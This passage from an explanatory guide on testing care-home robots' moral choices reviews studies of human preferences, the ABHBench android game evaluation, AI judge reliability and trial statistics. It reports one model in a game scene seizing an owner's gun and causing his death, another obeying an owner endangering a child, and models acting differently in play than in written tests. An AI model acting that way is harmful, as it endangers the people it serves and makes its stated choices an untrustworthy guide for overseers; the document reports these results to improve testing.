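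People's answers also depend heavily on the situation. In Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska's *When I Choose for You*, 20 people sat next to a research assistant who presented 42 dilemmas and asked "What should I do?" after each. Differences between dilemmas accounted for much more of the variation in answers than differences between people. People were more likely to follow a rule, such as telling the truth, when the dilemma concerned a personal relationship. The study is small and has not yet included a robot, but it gives a reason not to treat someone's answers to a few questions as a guide to all the others.

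Some people may not want the robot to choose at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. If a questionnaire offers only "help the woman" and "help the caller", residents can't say that they would rather the robot called a nurse.

### Judging a choice and acting on it

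A model's answers to written questions may not predict its choices when it plays a character in the scene. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play androids in *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about conflicts between people and humanlike robots. In one scene, the android can get information that would protect humans, but only by shooting another android. The researchers compared each model's choices in the game with its answers to a short written version of the dilemma.

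Nine of the 12 models chose significantly differently in the game than in the written version. GPT-4.1 mini shot the android every time in the written version and never in the game. o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, shot it 87% of the time in the written version and never in the game. Adding the game's dialogue to the written version lowered o3's rate to 64%, and adding both dialogue and pictures lowered it to 18%.

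Rewriting the prompts in the third person, so that the model judged an android's choice instead of making it, significantly changed the results in 13 of 35 comparisons, but not in a consistent direction. The details of the scene therefore seem to have a more consistent effect than whether the model makes the choice or judges it.

In another scene, closer to care work, an android's owner orders it to stay still while he endangers a child. GPT-4.1 mini consistently obeyed. GPT-4.1 always went to protect the child, but then took the owner's gun and made choices that led to his death. Since two models with almost the same name made opposite choices, a manufacturer that replaces one model with another should repeat the tests.

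None of this is direct evidence about physical robots. The models chose from a list of options in a fictional story, many of the choices concerned the survival of androids, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. But the results suggest that a tester should try the robot in the corridor, with a person at the rail, before relying on its written answers about what it would do there.

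### AI judges and human raters

Large collections of test scenes usually need AI judges, because people cannot check every scene. Han and colleagues compared their AI judge with two of the researchers on about 100 samples from each stage. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the judge passes bad samples or rejects good ones. For written scenes, the judge averaged 0.88 on the individual questions. But a scene had to pass all four questions to be kept, and the judge scored only 0.68 on that combined decision. The collection therefore probably includes some unrealistic scenes and leaves out some good ones.

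An AI judge may also miss the same situations as the models that wrote the scenes. If the models all omit residents who hate being touched, the judge won't flag the omission. People who work in the home can fill some of these gaps by describing awkward moments from the past month.

Close agreement among a few human raters doesn't mean that other people would judge the same way. Three ABHBench researchers rated every option for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. They agreed closely before discussing their differences, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Yet they counted shooting the android as the harmless option, because the information would protect humans.

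When raters disagree about how a care-home robot should behave, the disagreement is worth keeping, although researchers often settle on one label and test the robot against it. If 20 of 30 residents accept a rule and 10 do not, it matters whether those 10 are scattered around the building or are all the residents who use wheelchairs.

### The gap between choosing and doing

In RobotValues and in the four-country audit, the model only names an action. A real robot also has to carry it out, and the chance that it will fail can change which action is right. Suppose the woman at the rail has a 30% chance of falling if the robot stays back and pages the nurse. If the robot steadies her properly, her chance falls to 5%, but if it grips her badly, it rises to 90%:

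Chance of a fall = (chance of a good grip × 5%) + (chance of a bad grip × 90%)

With these invented figures, a robot that grips well 80% of the time reduces her chance of falling to 22%. One that grips well only 60% of the time raises it to 39%, so it should stay back. Both robots could give the same answer in a written test, even though it would be right for only one of them. The home can measure how often each robot grips well by having staff play the residents and using lukewarm water instead of soup.

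A physical trial takes much longer than a written question, so there will be fewer of them. If a robot makes no unacceptable choice in a series of independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below this limit:

Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

After 300 faultless trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the robot's error rate is 1%. A robot that faces 50 such choices a day could still get one wrong every other day. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the trials. Lin and colleagues' results with added objects are a good reason to include some changes that shouldn't affect the robot's choice, such as a vase on the windowsill.

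Testing also has to continue after the robot arrives, since no trial will include everything that happens in a building over a year. Each week, staff could review a sample of the robot's choices with the residents involved and add any bad choices to the next round of tests.

### What a tester should ask to see

- The robot's priorities in writing, with the name of whoever chose each one.
- Separate results for cases in which the home's instructions go against the model's usual choice.
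- Repeats of the same case with the options in a different order, the wording changed or an irrelevant object added.
- The views of residents, relatives and staff on choices the robot actually made, including the views of people who had to wait, with any disagreement left visible.
- Unedited video of the robot carrying out its choices, and a count of the attempts that failed.
- Proof that the results come from the model version now in the robot, and a commitment to repeat the tests after every update.
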